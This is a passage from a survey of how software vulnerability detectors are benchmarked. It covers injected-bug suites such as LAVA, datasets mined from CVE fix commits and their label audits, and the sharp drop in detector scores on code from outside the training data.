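Hazimeh and colleagues found an even larger distortion when they ran seven fuzzers on both LAVA-M and Magma. In ten runs on LAVA-M's `who` program, AFL++ (an extended version of AFL) triggered 819 different bugs and AFL triggered one, but the two performed about equally well on most of Magma's programs. Of the seven fuzzers, only AFL++ and honggfuzz did well on `who`, and both have features that help them match fixed values.

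Even AFL can find most injected bugs if it is given the constants in the compiled program. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022), whose team included three of LAVA's creators, tested eight fuzzers on 20 programs with injected bugs, using more than 83 years of processor time. In the 24-hour experiments, AFL found 15 of 861 injected bugs on its own and 655 with a list of the constants, because the list contained the values that LAVA's comparisons test for.

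Bundt and colleagues concluded that injected bugs are much easier to find than real ones, which seems to contradict the `base64` experiment. Both can be true if the fixed value is the only real obstacle, because a fuzzer is stuck until it guesses the value and has little left to do afterward. Angora, AFL and a third fuzzer each found most of the LAVA-M bugs within two hours. Rode0day's bugs took longer, but even in its harder programs the median was only about three hours. *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing* (2019) also reports that techniques following a simple pattern find all the LAVA-M bugs.

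Injected bugs are also easier to find because of where they are. LAVA can plant a bug only along a path that the program took in an observed run. Bundt and colleagues identified the code in three programs that fuzzers typically covered within an hour. Of the 204 injected bugs, 172 were at most one block of code away from it. Two real bugs in `file`, a utility that identifies file types, were at least two functions away.

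The programs contained at least 50 publicly reported bugs, and no fuzzer found any of them. This is the study's most striking result, but the test setup weakens it as evidence. Most of the 50 needed AddressSanitizer to show up reliably, and the researchers had not switched it on. The 17 bugs in the network tool tcpdump that came with a triggering input all needed command-line options that the tests didn't use, so no fuzzer could have found them. In a later experiment, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four bugs in `file`.

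A selection effect also influenced the comparison of new injected bugs with the real bugs left in `file`. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been fuzzing the program for years, so developers had probably fixed its easy bugs already. The comparison is therefore very informative about searching mature software but less so about newly written code, which may still have easy bugs.

### Injection without a fixed value

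Kashyap and colleagues used a system called Bug-Injector to put Juliet snippets into real programs. It records the values of a program's variables during test runs and searches for a point where they already meet the conditions for a bug, such as the null pointer in grep, so it doesn't need LAVA's comparison. Each modified program comes with an input that runs the injected code.

Kashyap and colleagues doubt that a bug has to be rare to be realistic. They note that many famous bugs, including Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, are in code that runs on most inputs. Rarity matters for testing a fuzzer, because a common bug would crash the program at once, but not for testing a static analyser. They found LAVA unsuitable for comparing static analysers.

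Zhang, Patterson and colleagues (2022), in *FIXREVERTER*, built a tool that searches a program for code that matches a known pattern in developers' bug fixes. If static analysis confirms that certain conditions hold, the tool undoes that code. This leaves the kind of flaw that a programmer could have left in, with no artificial number guarding it. The patterns cover only fixes at a single location, so FixReverter can't reproduce bugs whose fixes affect several blocks, as the fixes for a third of Magma's bugs did.

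The fuzzers in this study reported 219 different bugs, and 19% of these were found by only one fuzzer. Performance varied with both the fuzzer and the program. Bundt and colleagues likewise found no fuzzer that was best on every program, though QSYM, which combines fuzzing with symbolic execution, found the most bugs in ten of the 16 Rode0day programs. On Magma, the ranking also depended on running time. Honggfuzz was faster in the first 24 hours, but in week-long runs a variant of AFL triggered 11 further bugs that honggfuzz missed. All three studies give reason to distrust a ranking based on one set of programs or one time limit.

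### Bugs written by neural networks and language models

Newer tools learn to write bugs from examples of past vulnerabilities. The first attempts used neural code editors, which are networks trained to rewrite code. Injection was meant for real programs, but the editors' best accuracy on real code was only 10.03%, compared with 79.40% on synthetic code.

VinJ, a later tool, made about 686,000 samples, of which 69% were truly vulnerable. At that rate, about 213,000 samples are labelled vulnerable but aren't. In a test set of all these samples, a perfect detector would correctly not flag the mislabelled ones, so its measured recall would be 69%, while a detector that flagged every sample would score 100%.

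In 2026 researchers tested how well seven language models could inject bugs into working programs. With the best prompts, success rates reached 93% on synthetic code and 88% on real code. The models could also make changes across several lines, which earlier tools could not. But they strongly tended to replace existing code, unlike the edits in the real vulnerabilities, and their success varied between weakness types. Training on the samples improved detectors. Using the samples as test material is risky because a detector could learn to recognise the style of the edit instead of the flaw.

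*Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with several flaws per file. It uses long source files from GitHub in four programming languages. The language model Qwen2.5-32B chose weaknesses that would fit each file and rewrote the code to include one, three, five or nine of them. Five models, including Qwen2.5-32B, then had to list every weakness type present. Llama-3.3-70B performed best overall, but its recall fell from 94% on C files with one flaw to 46% on those with nine.

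The original files are labeled as free of vulnerabilities, so if a model finds a real flaw that was already in the code, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm. This should lower precision, yet nearly every precision score in the paper is 99% or higher. It is hard to see how models could search long files from GitHub for 25 weakness types and almost never report one that wasn't injected. The results also appear to contain a copying error, because one model's Python scores match its C scores in every digit. For Llama-3.3-70B on Python, recall rose from 51% to 59% as the number of flaws increased. Testing whether a model stops too early is a good idea, but these figures are weak evidence that models do.

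Running the modified program would catch many bad labels. *Toward Scalable Automated Repository-Level Datasets for Software Vulnerability Detection* (Lbath, 2026) describes a planned system of AI agents that would do this for whole projects. One agent would choose a weakness and where to put it, a second would write the change, a third would check that the change looks plausible, and a fourth would rebuild the project and run its tests. A fifth would then try to produce a proof of vulnerability. The paper is a doctoral research plan and has no results yet.

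### How far the case for injection holds

Despite their findings, Bundt and colleagues did not want to give up on injected bugs. Injection takes little effort and can produce as many bugs as a researcher needs, in known locations. Each of these advantages has limits.

The answers are reliable for the injected bugs, at least where someone has run a triggering input, but they don't cover anything else in the program. LAVA sometimes introduced extra bugs by accident, such as a use-after-free, and the tools under test found some of them. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues had to remove these and repeat the runs. Anyone measuring precision therefore still has to check every report that doesn't match an injected bug.

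Injecting many bugs reduces the role of chance, but it doesn't make the bugs more varied. Each of the 18 bugs that the symbolic-execution tool found in `who` depended on one of just two pieces of input data. LAVA also added so much code to `who` that the original program made up only 5.3% of the result, and fuzzers spent about 43% of their time in the added code. LAVA's creators did not expect it ever to inject logic errors or mistakes in cryptography.

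A language model can't have memorised newly planted bugs, just as it can't have memorised CyberSecEval 2's randomly generated programs. *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016), by LAVA's creators, already described a service that would give tool developers fresh test programs on demand and grade their answers. But a model may well have seen the original program, and could notice the changed line without understanding why it is dangerous. New bugs from the same generator also follow the same patterns, so a tool tuned to LAVA's fixed values would do just as well on a new batch.

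Control over difficulty is the advantage with the most direct test. In an earlier set of 69 bugs, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues varied how many different values would trigger a bug:

| Values that trigger the bug | Bugs | Found by the fuzzer | Found by symbolic execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 8% |
| 128 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 16,384 | 11 | 9% | 9% |
| About 2.1 million | 14 | 79% | 21% |
| About 268 million | 12 | 75% | 0% |

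The setting affected how hard the bugs were for the fuzzer to find, much as intended. It made no consistent difference to the other tool, because solving an equation is no harder when only one value fits. That tool was limited by how deep into the program it could get. A researcher can therefore make a bug harder for one kind of detector to find, but no single scale of difficulty applies to all of them.

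Attempts to make the trigger more complex have had mixed success. Bundt and colleagues extended LAVA so that a bug could depend on three input values, for example when xy − z = C, where C is a fixed number. Several fuzzers got around this by setting x and y to zero. That leaves −z = C, which is no harder to satisfy than the single comparison in the original LAVA. Even AFL found one of these bugs, probably because C was in its list of constants.

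## Datasets mined from published security fixes

When open-source developers fix a vulnerability, the fix stays in the project's public commit history. Researchers can therefore collect flaws that programmers made by accident, instead of writing or injecting their own. Labelling a function as vulnerable used to require an expert, but according to Nong and colleagues, fix commits turned it into a data-engineering problem. Detectors are still trained mainly on datasets built this way, and many researchers also test them on a held-out part of the same data.

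### From a CVE record to a labelled function

Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen (2021), in *CVEfixes*, published a tool that collects such data automatically. Its steps are typical:

1. Download all CVE records from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where NIST adds severity scores, CWE categories and links to them.
2. Keep the records that link to a fix commit on GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket, three websites that host source code.
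3. Copy each project's history and take the changed files as they were just before and just after the fix.
4. Extract the functions that the commit changed, in both versions.

When a commit fixes a flaw, researchers usually label the old version of every function it changed as vulnerable. For safe examples, they use the new versions, the functions in the same files that the commit did not change, or both. By 9 June 2021, 5,365 CVE records had usable links to fixes, which led to 5,495 commits in 1,754 projects.

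The labelling rule assumes that a fix commit changes only vulnerable functions. Suppose that a program copies records from a file into a buffer without checking their length, and that a developer repairs this in a commit that changes five functions:

| Function | What the commit did | Mined label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_record` | Added the missing length check | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
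| `load_file` | Passed the buffer size to `read_record` | Vulnerable | Safe |
| `load_stream` | Passed the buffer size to `read_record` | Vulnerable | Safe |
| `print_error` | Added a message for the new error | Vulnerable | Safe |
| `close_file` | Changed the indentation | Vulnerable | Safe |

Four of the five labels are wrong, so a perfect detector would score only 20% recall, while one that flags everything would score 100%. Mislabelled samples from the injection tool VinJ distort recall in the same way.

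*MONO* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the fix for CVE-2018-5269, in which one change repaired the flaw and the rest replaced one kind of internal check with another. MegaVul, a large mined dataset, labels 15 functions from this commit as vulnerable, and 14 of those labels are wrong. In CVEfixes, the web publishing system GeniXCMS accounts for at most 43 of the fix commits but for 14,235 of the 50,322 changed functions. It is unlikely that more than a small part of the GeniXCMS functions were vulnerable.

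### Five datasets and how they differ

The best-known mined datasets differ mainly in where their builders looked for fixes. The sizes below come from *DiverseVul* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023), and those for CVEfixes and CrossVul cover only the C and C++ code.

| Dataset | Source of the fixes | Labelling | Languages | Projects | Functions labelled vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | Commit messages with security keywords | Experts judged each commit | C | 2 | 11,888 (46%) |
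| Big-Vul | CVE records | Automatic | C, C++ | 348 | 11,823 (4%) |
| CVEfixes | CVE records | Automatic | 27 | 564 | 8,932 (5%) |
| CrossVul | CVE records | Automatic | Over 40 | 498 | 6,884 (5%) |
| DiverseVul | Two websites that track security issues | Automatic, with some commits checked by hand | C, C++ | 797 | 18,945 (5%) |

*Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) has a much larger share of vulnerable functions than the other datasets because it takes its safe functions from a different source. They come from commits that matched a security keyword but that experts judged not to fix a vulnerability, and there were about as many of these commits as real fixes. The other datasets include unchanged functions, which greatly outnumber the changed ones. Zhou, Siow and colleagues built their dataset from four projects and released the data for two, FFmpeg and QEMU.

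According to *Code Vulnerability Detection* (2024), a comparison of language models, CrossVul pairs whole source files with their repaired versions. For DiverseVul, Chen and colleagues had to separate commits that fixed flaws from commits that introduced them, because developers discussing a flaw often link to both and a script can easily confuse the two. They discarded links from comments containing "introduced" or "first included", and checked by hand every commit that changed ten or more functions.

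PatchDB, another collection of security fixes, contains only the changed lines and doesn't identify the project each change came from. Chen and colleagues could not use it because nobody can reconstruct the full functions from that information.

### How many of the labels are right

Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, checked 70 functions labelled vulnerable from each of four datasets. Two of the researchers independently read each fix commit and any accompanying description, then judged whether the changed lines were related to the reported flaw. They settled disagreements by discussion and counted ambiguous labels as correct. They found no errors in Juliet, the template suite, but many in the three datasets of real code. D2A, whose builders had looked for static-analysis warnings that disappeared after a bug fix, was the least accurate,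 with only 29% of the labels checked being correct.

Chen and colleagues were stricter, accepting a label only if the flaw was in the labelled function and a reader could recognise it without seeing other functions. They checked 50 functions from DiverseVul and 50 from a pool of Big-Vul, CVEfixes and CrossVul. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), Ding, Fu and colleagues applied the same standard to 50 functions each from Devign, two other datasets and their own, PrimeVul, using three annotators and a majority vote. They quoted Chen and colleagues' figures for the remaining datasets.

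| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80% | | 24% |
| Big-Vul | 54% | 25% | |
| CVEfixes | | 52% | |
| CrossVul | | 48% | |
| DiverseVul | | 60% | |
| VulnPatchPairs (pairs taken from Devign) | | | 36% |
| SVEN (small, labelled by hand) | | | 94% |
| PrimeVul (two labelling rules) | | | 86% and 92% |

Some of these percentages are based on very few functions. The 25% for Big-Vul is consistent with 8 correct labels out of 32, and with a sample that small the true figure could plausibly be from about 13% to 42%. Two of the three teams also graded their own dataset alongside others, and both teams' datasets did well.

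The gap between 80% and 24% for Devign is too large to be chance. The stricter standard explains some of it, but the teams also disagreed about the commits. Ding and colleagues concluded that many of Devign's commits don't fix a vulnerability, while Croft and colleagues found this problem in only about 5 of their 70 labels. The two teams probably distinguished security fixes from ordinary bug fixes differently. A change that stops FFmpeg from crashing on a damaged video file could count as either, and curl's maintainers treat many such crashes as plain bugs.

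Devign's labels are also based on limited expert review. Four professional security researchers spent 600 hours judging 48,687 commits in two rounds, an average of about 44 seconds per commit for both rounds combined. They then applied each commit's label to every function it had changed.

The most common cause of wrong labels in Big-Vul was choosing a commit that wasn't the fix, which accounted for about 15 of the 32 errors Croft and colleagues found. Most of these involved Google's browser project Chromium, which supplies 36% of Big-Vul's vulnerable functions. Chromium's main repository isn't on GitHub, so Big-Vul's builders often traced its CVE records to the wrong change. The other errors were split between irrelevant changes and cleanup that accompanied the fix. In DiverseVul, 4% of the labels Chen and colleagues checked came from commits that changed only the spacing of a function.

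PrimeVul's first labelling rule marks a function as vulnerable only if it is the only one the commit changed. The second marks a function as vulnerable if the NVD description names it, or names its file and the commit changed no other function in that file. Either rule would remove the four wrong labels in the five-function example. The first would also remove `read_record`, so PrimeVul is smaller than DiverseVul even though it combines data from four datasets.

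Gao and colleagues used a language model to relabel far more data than a person could read. They gave it each code change, the commit message and any discussion among the developers, but withheld the CVE description because it tends to make any change sound like a security fix. The model classified 31% of MegaVul's 20,305 patches as unrelated to security, and most of these were ordinary bug fixes or new features.

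Three experts then judged 500 of the patches without first seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on all 350 patches that it had confidently called security fixes, but they also found security fixes among the 150 it had rejected. There were 19 of these, typically fixes for memory leaks or crashes. That suggests the real share of security fixes is about 27%. The team also ran the model on 500 samples from PrimeVul, and experts confirmed that about 21% were not security fixes. This is hard to reconcile with the label accuracies of 86% and 92% that PrimeVul's builders measured, though the two teams may again have drawn the line between bugs and vulnerabilities differently.

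### Labels that the code cannot settle

Some code is correctly labeled as vulnerable, but nobody could tell that from the code alone. The fix for CVE-2022-20500 catches an exception that could otherwise make a device restart repeatedly. The old method declared that it might throw this exception, which is normal in Java, and nothing in the method shows the effect on the device. The fix for CVE-2023-45871 adds a check of one setting on a particular network device, and only someone who knows the hardware would notice that the check was missing.

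Gao and colleagues call such cases undecidable patches. To estimate how common they are, they had two language-model agents trace the cause of each flaw through the project's code, with up to eight rounds of requests for more of it. The agents started with 5,573 CVEs that had passed the first filter and failed to explain 1,106. The researchers examined 100 of these failures by hand and classified 84 as undecidable:

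- 28 depended on what happens when the program runs, or on how the whole system works.
- 21 broke an unwritten rule of the application.
- 18 added a defensive check that may or may not have been needed.
- 9 required outside knowledge, for example about a device.
- 8 were really new features or optimisations that had received a CVE.

The other 16 were tool failures. If 84% of all the unexplained CVEs are undecidable, they make up 16.7% of the total. This figure can't be added to the 31%, because it is a share of CVEs and the 31% is a share of patches.

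The 16.7% figure is much too low for a dataset of isolated functions, because the agents could look up code anywhere in the project. In 89% of the CVEs that they did explain, the cause lay at least partly outside the changed function, so a detector that sees only that function would often have to guess in these cases too. However, experts rejected 8 of the 50 explanations they checked.

Someone who reads the commit can correct a wrong label, and the sample is then as good as any other. If a label is undecidable, two careful readers of the code could disagree without either making a mistake, so the builder has to add the missing information or drop the sample. This happens when a function contains only part of a flaw, too little for a reader to recognise it. In their audits, Chen and colleagues counted such labels as wrong, while Croft and colleagues counted them as correct.

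### What never gets into a mined dataset

Even with perfect labels, these datasets would contain only flaws that somebody found, published and linked to a commit. A search of CVE records misses any flaw that a project fixed without requesting a CVE. A keyword search of commit messages, like Devign's, misses fixes whose messages don't mention security, which is often the case in curl.

These datasets also omit many vulnerabilities whose records don't link to a fix. Almost a fifth of the linked fixes were on websites that the CVEfixes tool doesn't cover. Closed-source software is absent because outsiders can't see its commits. CVEfixes has 5,365 records from all years up to 2021, fewer than a seventh of the number of CVEs published in 2024 alone.

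The flaw also has to be inside a function. If a program is insecure because of a bad default setting, the fix may change only a configuration file. A mistake in a system's design may have no single fix. The datasets also miss some ordinary coding errors. The repair for CVE-2023-42753, a flaw in the Linux kernel, added one line that defines a macro (a named piece of code that the compiler inserts elsewhere). The line is outside any function, so a script that extracts changed functions would find nothing.

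The remaining data is mostly C and C++ code from a few large projects. CVEfixes covers 27 languages, but nine have fewer than 100 changed files each. The audits by Chen et al. and Croft et al. covered only C and C++. The Linux kernel accounts for 18% of the CVEs in CVEfixes, and the top ten projects account for 32%.

The mix of weaknesses is just as uneven. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) merged seven datasets and counted how often each weakness in the CWE Top 25, MITRE's list of the most dangerous types, appeared. Improper input validation was 166 times as common as hard-coded passwords and keys. They also found that many category labels were out of date, with only 43% of those in DiverseVul and 71% of those in Big-Vul matching the NVD's current labels.

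### Which errors raise a score and which lower it

Hidden flaws in functions labelled "safe" lower a good detector's score, because finding one counts as a false alarm. Big-Vul labels untouched functions safe, but Croft and colleagues found that developers later fixed some of them as vulnerabilities. Few such cases are known, though in an earlier dataset they had found at least twice as many hidden vulnerabilities as recorded ones. Undecidable labels also lower the best achievable score, except for a model that has memorised the published fix. A detector that names the right weakness loses marks where the CWE label is outdated.

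Devign contains similar numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, which makes precision higher than it would be in practice, where vulnerable code is far rarer. Copies of the same function in the training and test data can also raise scores.

Wrong "vulnerable" labels can lower or raise a detector's score. They lower the recall of a detector that judges the code correctly, as in the five-function example, but a classifier trained on the same dataset can learn the errors and get credit for repeating them. Croft and colleagues' results are good evidence of this. By their lenient audit, 54% of Big-Vul's vulnerable labels are right, so a detector that reported only real flaws could have a recall of at most about 54%. LineVul, a trained classifier, reached 77%, with a precision of 92%. Removing duplicates made almost no difference. At least a quarter of the functions LineVul was credited with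 finding must therefore have been wrongly labelled, and it had probably learned to recognise something else that the functions changed by fixes have in common.

A second test supports the same conclusion. Croft and colleagues retrained LineVul and ran it on the functions they had checked by hand. All of these were originally labelled vulnerable, so LineVul's precision under the old labels was necessarily 100%. With corrected labels, it fell to about 71% on Devign, 50% on Big-Vul and 20% on D2A. Flagging every function would have given 80%, 54% and 29%. The samples are too small to conclude that LineVul did worse than that, but it showed no sign of distinguishing real flaws from mislabelled functions.

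The mix of weaknesses in a dataset can also raise or lower a score, as it does in template suites. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the language model CodeT5 found 39% of the functions with buffer errors, a broad category, but 18% of those with a use-after-free.

### The case for mining

Mined datasets contain flaws that developers actually introduced, and these are far more varied than injected flaws. DiverseVul alone covers 150 CWE categories. The undecidable patches complicate scoring, but they are a fair sample of what maintainers have to fix, and templates and injection tools are unlikely to produce them.

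Careful expert labelling can't match this scale. SVEN, the most accurate dataset in the audits, has 803 vulnerable functions in nine CWE categories. If 60% of DiverseVul's labels are right, it has about 11,400 correctly labelled vulnerable functions, roughly 15 times as many as SVEN. Devign was an attempt at expert labelling on a larger scale. The work took 600 hours, and a later team rejected most of the labels.

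The amount of training data affects how detectors compare with each other, as well as how well each one performs. Chen and colleagues trained 11 models on different amounts of data and tested them all on the same functions. After training only on CVEfixes, the smallest dataset, an older type of neural network did about as well as the language models. After training on all the datasets combined, every language model beat it. The best one, NatGen, scored an F1 of 12% with CVEfixes and 47% with the five earlier datasets combined, but adding DiverseVul improved it almost no further. The test functions came from the same pool and had the same kinds of label errors, so some of the improvement may come from models learning those errors. Even so, a researcher with only CVEfixes would have wrongly concluded that the two types of model were about equally good.

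Most mined datasets also record where each sample came from, so other researchers can check and improve the data. Gao and colleagues recovered the complete source code for 98% of the MegaVul CVEs that passed their filter, years after many of the fixes. With that code, a later team can restore the missing context, match each flaw with its repair, or try to build and run the old version.

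## The same detectors tested on code from outside their dataset

Croft and colleagues' audit suggested that LineVul could score well on Big-Vul without recognising many real flaws. Testing a detector on code from outside its dataset is a more direct way to find out what it has learned. Researchers have done this since 2020, mostly with trained classifiers, and scores usually fell sharply. The reason for the drop is harder to identify, because the new code tends to differ from the old in several ways at once.

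*An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models* (2022) reproduced 11 of these classifiers from papers published since 2018. Some turn a function into a graph of how data and control pass between its statements, and others process it as a sequence of words and symbols.

### Copies in the test set

*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) tested existing detectors on real-world code, and their performance fell by more than half. The paper concluded that existing datasets were too simple to represent real vulnerabilities. It also found that up to 68% of samples were duplicated between the training and test sets. The paper introduced a new detector and a new dataset, both called ReVeal, with the dataset drawn from Chromium and Debian.

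Duplicates between the training and test data raise a detector's score because it can memorise the answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 functions, half of them vulnerable, and 680 have an exact copy in the training data. A detector that has memorised its training data gets those 680 right. If it guesses on the other 320, it gets about 160 right, for an accuracy of 84%. On new code, its accuracy would be 50%.

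The amount of duplication varies widely between mined datasets. When Li and colleagues merged seven of them, they found that 54% of the pairs of old and new functions in CVEfixes repeated another pair in the same dataset. In Big-Vul the figure was 0.09%, which fits Croft and colleagues' finding that removing duplicates hardly changed LineVul's score there. Datasets can also overlap. About 71% of PrimeVul's samples are also in DiverseVul, so training on one and testing on the other is barely a test on outside code.

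Removing exact copies may not be enough. Li and colleagues revised their paper several times, and its figures differ between versions. The figures here come from the latest version, dated January 2026, unless stated otherwise. In an earlier version, they split each dataset at random, and UniXcoder, a small language model, reached 71% accuracy on CVEfixes and 78% on Big-Vul. In the latest version, they trained on older samples and tested on newer ones, and the same model reached 51% and 67%. A random split can put functions from the same commit in both the training and test sets, which a split by date mostly prevents. They also changed how they removed duplicates and how long they trained the model, so the split may not account for the whole difference.

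### From fix commits to whole codebases

Someone scanning a project has to run the detector on all of its code, not only on the files that a fix touched. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) built the Real-Vul dataset to test detectors under this condition in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*. They took the ten projects with the most vulnerabilities in Big-Vul, sorted the vulnerable functions by the date of the fix, and kept the latest 20% for testing. They added every other function from a later copy of each project. The test set has 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 others, so about one function in 824 is vulnerable.

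The team labeled the other functions "uncertain" instead of safe, since some could contain unreported flaws. They also removed contradictory labels. In the ReVeal dataset, 15% of the vulnerable samples appeared again as non-vulnerable, because one commit had left a function unchanged and a later one had fixed it.

They ran four detectors on the detectors' original test data and then on Real-Vul:

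| Detector | Original data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | SARD | 87% → 1% | 98% → 87% | 93% → 2% |
| LineVul | Big-Vul | 96% → 1% | 84% → 90% | 90% → 2% |
| ReVeal | ReVeal | 29% → 10% | 59% → 80% | 38% → 17% |
| IVDetect | Mixed real projects | 39% → 2% | 63% → 84% | 24%* → 2% |

*The precision and recall in this row imply an F1 of about 48%.

DeepWukong had the largest fall in F1, 91 points, but the two scores come from separately trained detectors. Chakraborty and colleagues trained the first on SARD's artificial programs and a new one on Big-Vul for the second test. LineVul's 95-point fall in precision is a cleaner comparison because the detector stayed the same.

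The base rate explains more than half of that fall. LineVul's scores on Big-Vul imply that it flagged at most about 1% of the safe functions there. Vulnerable functions are much rarer in Real-Vul, so the same rate would have given a precision of about 9% or higher. But LineVul flagged about 13% of the safe functions in Real-Vul. That made 114,629 false alarms, or 115 for each correct report. A change in base rate can't explain why it flagged a much larger share of safe functions.

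The rise in recall is less impressive than it looks, because LineVul had probably been trained on most of Real-Vul's vulnerable functions. Those functions come from Big-Vul, and LineVul's training data was a random 80% of Big-Vul. When the team retrained all four detectors on the older part of Real-Vul, with equal numbers of vulnerable and other functions, recall fell to 53% for DeepWukong, 45% for ReVeal and 32% for IVDetect. LineVul's recall was 99%, but its precision was still only 11%.

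The team then tested the retrained detectors on the original datasets. LineVul's F1 was 20% on Real-Vul and 75% on Big-Vul, while DeepWukong's was 2% on Real-Vul and 84% on SARD. Only the test data changed, so this is good evidence that the older tests were easier.

Some of the paper's other results are less reliable. It reports 320,128 false alarms for ReVeal, but a precision of 10% would mean about 8,000. All four detectors had their lowest F1 on high-severity flaws, at 9–11%, compared with 17–27% for medium severity. However, high-severity flaws made up only 5% of the vulnerabilities, and rarity alone can lower F1.

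Chakraborty and colleagues blamed many of the false alarms on detectors reacting to particular words in the code. When they tested this statistically for LineVul, they found no significant difference between its false alarms and its correct reports. A second experiment fits their explanation better. They added dead code, which has no effect on what a program does, to the vulnerable training samples to vary their wording. LineVul's precision rose from 11% to 37%, but its recall fell from 99% to 65%.

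### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, trained four detectors on each of four datasets and tested each version on all four datasets. The datasets were Juliet, Devign, Big-Vul and ICVul, a mined dataset whose builders had filtered out suspicious fix commits. Lu and Lagaisse removed duplicate functions within each dataset and used the same test functions for every version of a detector.

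LineVul's F1 scores show the general pattern. The last column gives the score for flagging every function, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset:

| Tested on | Trained on Juliet | Trained on Devign | Trained on Big-Vul | Trained on ICVul | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | 95% | 53% | 0% | 31% | 54% |
| Devign | 54% | 60% | 2% | 58% | 63% |
| Big-Vul | 11% | 9% | 91% | 12% | 11% |
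| ICVul | 51% | 56% | 13% | 52% | 58% |

After training on Juliet, LineVul has an F1 score of 54% on Devign and 51% on ICVul, lower than it would get by flagging every function as vulnerable. It doesn't clearly beat that baseline on any unfamiliar dataset, or on Devign and ICVul even after training on those same datasets. A useless detector can therefore look moderately good on F1 alone when about half the test functions are vulnerable.

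Lu and Lagaisse probably copied the 91% F1 for Big-Vul, and the precision and recall given with it, from LineVul's original paper instead of measuring them. All three scores match that paper's and are whole numbers, while the neighbouring results have two decimal places.

Accuracy was also misleading because a model could score well by labelling nearly everything safe. VulBERTa, a language model trained on C and C++ code, did this on Big-Vul. After training on that dataset, it had an accuracy of 94% but an F1 of 0.2%. The software that prepares code for VulBERTa had discarded part of Big-Vul, and only 6% of the dataset was vulnerable to begin with.

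Security patch detectors, which classify code changes instead of functions, have a similar problem. When researchers trained them on fixes linked to CVEs and tested them on fixes in the wild, F1 fell by up to 90%. Fixes in the wild may not mention security, so a detector that has learned the wording of CVE-linked commits may fail to recognize them.

### Vulnerabilities disclosed after training

Lu and Lagaisse also built VentiVul, a test set of vulnerabilities disclosed from 1 May 2025 onward. The first version of their paper used 20 from the Linux kernel. The revised version has 200, half from Linux and half from Chromium, and the researchers checked each one by hand. VentiVul also includes the other functions in the affected files. Of its 13,326 functions, 263 are vulnerable.

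After training on each of the four older datasets, ReVeal and LineVul had F1 scores between 3.5% and 8.7% on VentiVul. Flagging every function would give about 3.9%. LineVul trained on Devign flagged almost every function, with 100% recall and 2% precision. ReVeal trained on Big-Vul had the best result, but it found only 24% of the vulnerable functions and raised about 18 false alarms for each one it found. VentiVul covers only files known to contain a vulnerability, so precision would be even lower on a whole project.

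The results by project suggest that LineVul had learned the style of a project's code more than the signs of a flaw. When trained on Big-Vul, whose largest source of functions labelled vulnerable is Chromium, it flagged at least one vulnerable function for 76% of the Chromium CVEs and none of the Linux ones. When trained on ICVul, it did so for 50% of the Chromium CVEs and 96% of the Linux ones. Both projects are large programs in similar languages, so a detector that recognised the flaws themselves should not vary this much.

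Lu and Lagaisse also tried four openly available language models without extra training, and none had an F1 above 5.5% when unusable answers counted as wrong. This is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026, because all four models came out before May 2025 and the largest has 32 billion parameters. The models also had to judge each function in isolation and reply in at most 384 tokens, or roughly 300 words.

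### When scores rise outside the dataset

Li and colleagues built a benchmark, BenchVul, to test detectors trained on any of the mined datasets. They started from the CWE Top 25, merged overlapping categories to leave 21, and for each collected 50 vulnerable functions with their fixes. A language model first removed code changes unrelated to security. A person then checked every remaining pair, keeping only flaws recognisable from the function alone. Seven researchers reviewed a sample of 275 pairs and accepted 92%.

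Real examples ran out quickly under these rules. Only 190 of the 1,050 pairs are real, and language models generated the other 860.

The team also built a training set, TitanVul, from the same seven datasets. One language-model agent judged whether each code change fixed a vulnerability, a second looked for mistakes in that judgement, and a third weighed both and gave a score. After this filtering, 38,548 vulnerable functions remained, along with their fixes. Six researchers checked 400 of these pairs and found 94% valid. Li and colleagues removed any samples that were also in BenchVul.

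They then trained five small language models on each dataset. The results below are accuracies for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, generally the strongest of the five. Half the functions in each test are vulnerable, so guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Same dataset | BenchVul, real | BenchVul, generated | BenchVul, C and C++ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 70% | 49% | 52% | 52% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 56% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
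| SafeCoder | 53% | 54% | 55% | 60% |
| PrimeVul | 54% | 55% | 70% | 74% |
| DiverseVul | 54% | 65% | 72% | 76% |
| CleanVul | 57% | 79% | 75% | 78% |
| CVEfixes | 52% | 84% | 70% | 75% |
| TitanVul | 59% | 88% | 79% | 78% |

A model trained on Big-Vul follows the familiar pattern, with the best score on Big-Vul's own test data and a score no better than guessing elsewhere. A model trained on CVEfixes seems to have learned almost nothing when tested on newer CVEfixes samples, yet it classifies 84% of BenchVul's real functions correctly. The most likely reason is that BenchVul contains only clear cases, while CVEfixes has many wrong labels and flaws that nobody could recognise from one function. A poor test set can therefore lead researchers to underestimate what a detector has learned, as well as overestimate it.

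The real part of BenchVul is also narrow. Three weaknesses make up 149 of its 190 pairs: SQL injection, command injection and cross-site scripting (in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in another user's browser). The other 41 pairs cover four more types, none of them memory errors. CVEfixes and CleanVul contain many web flaws, while memory errors dominate Big-Vul and PrimeVul. The real column therefore partly measures whether the training data covered the kinds of flaw that BenchVul tests.

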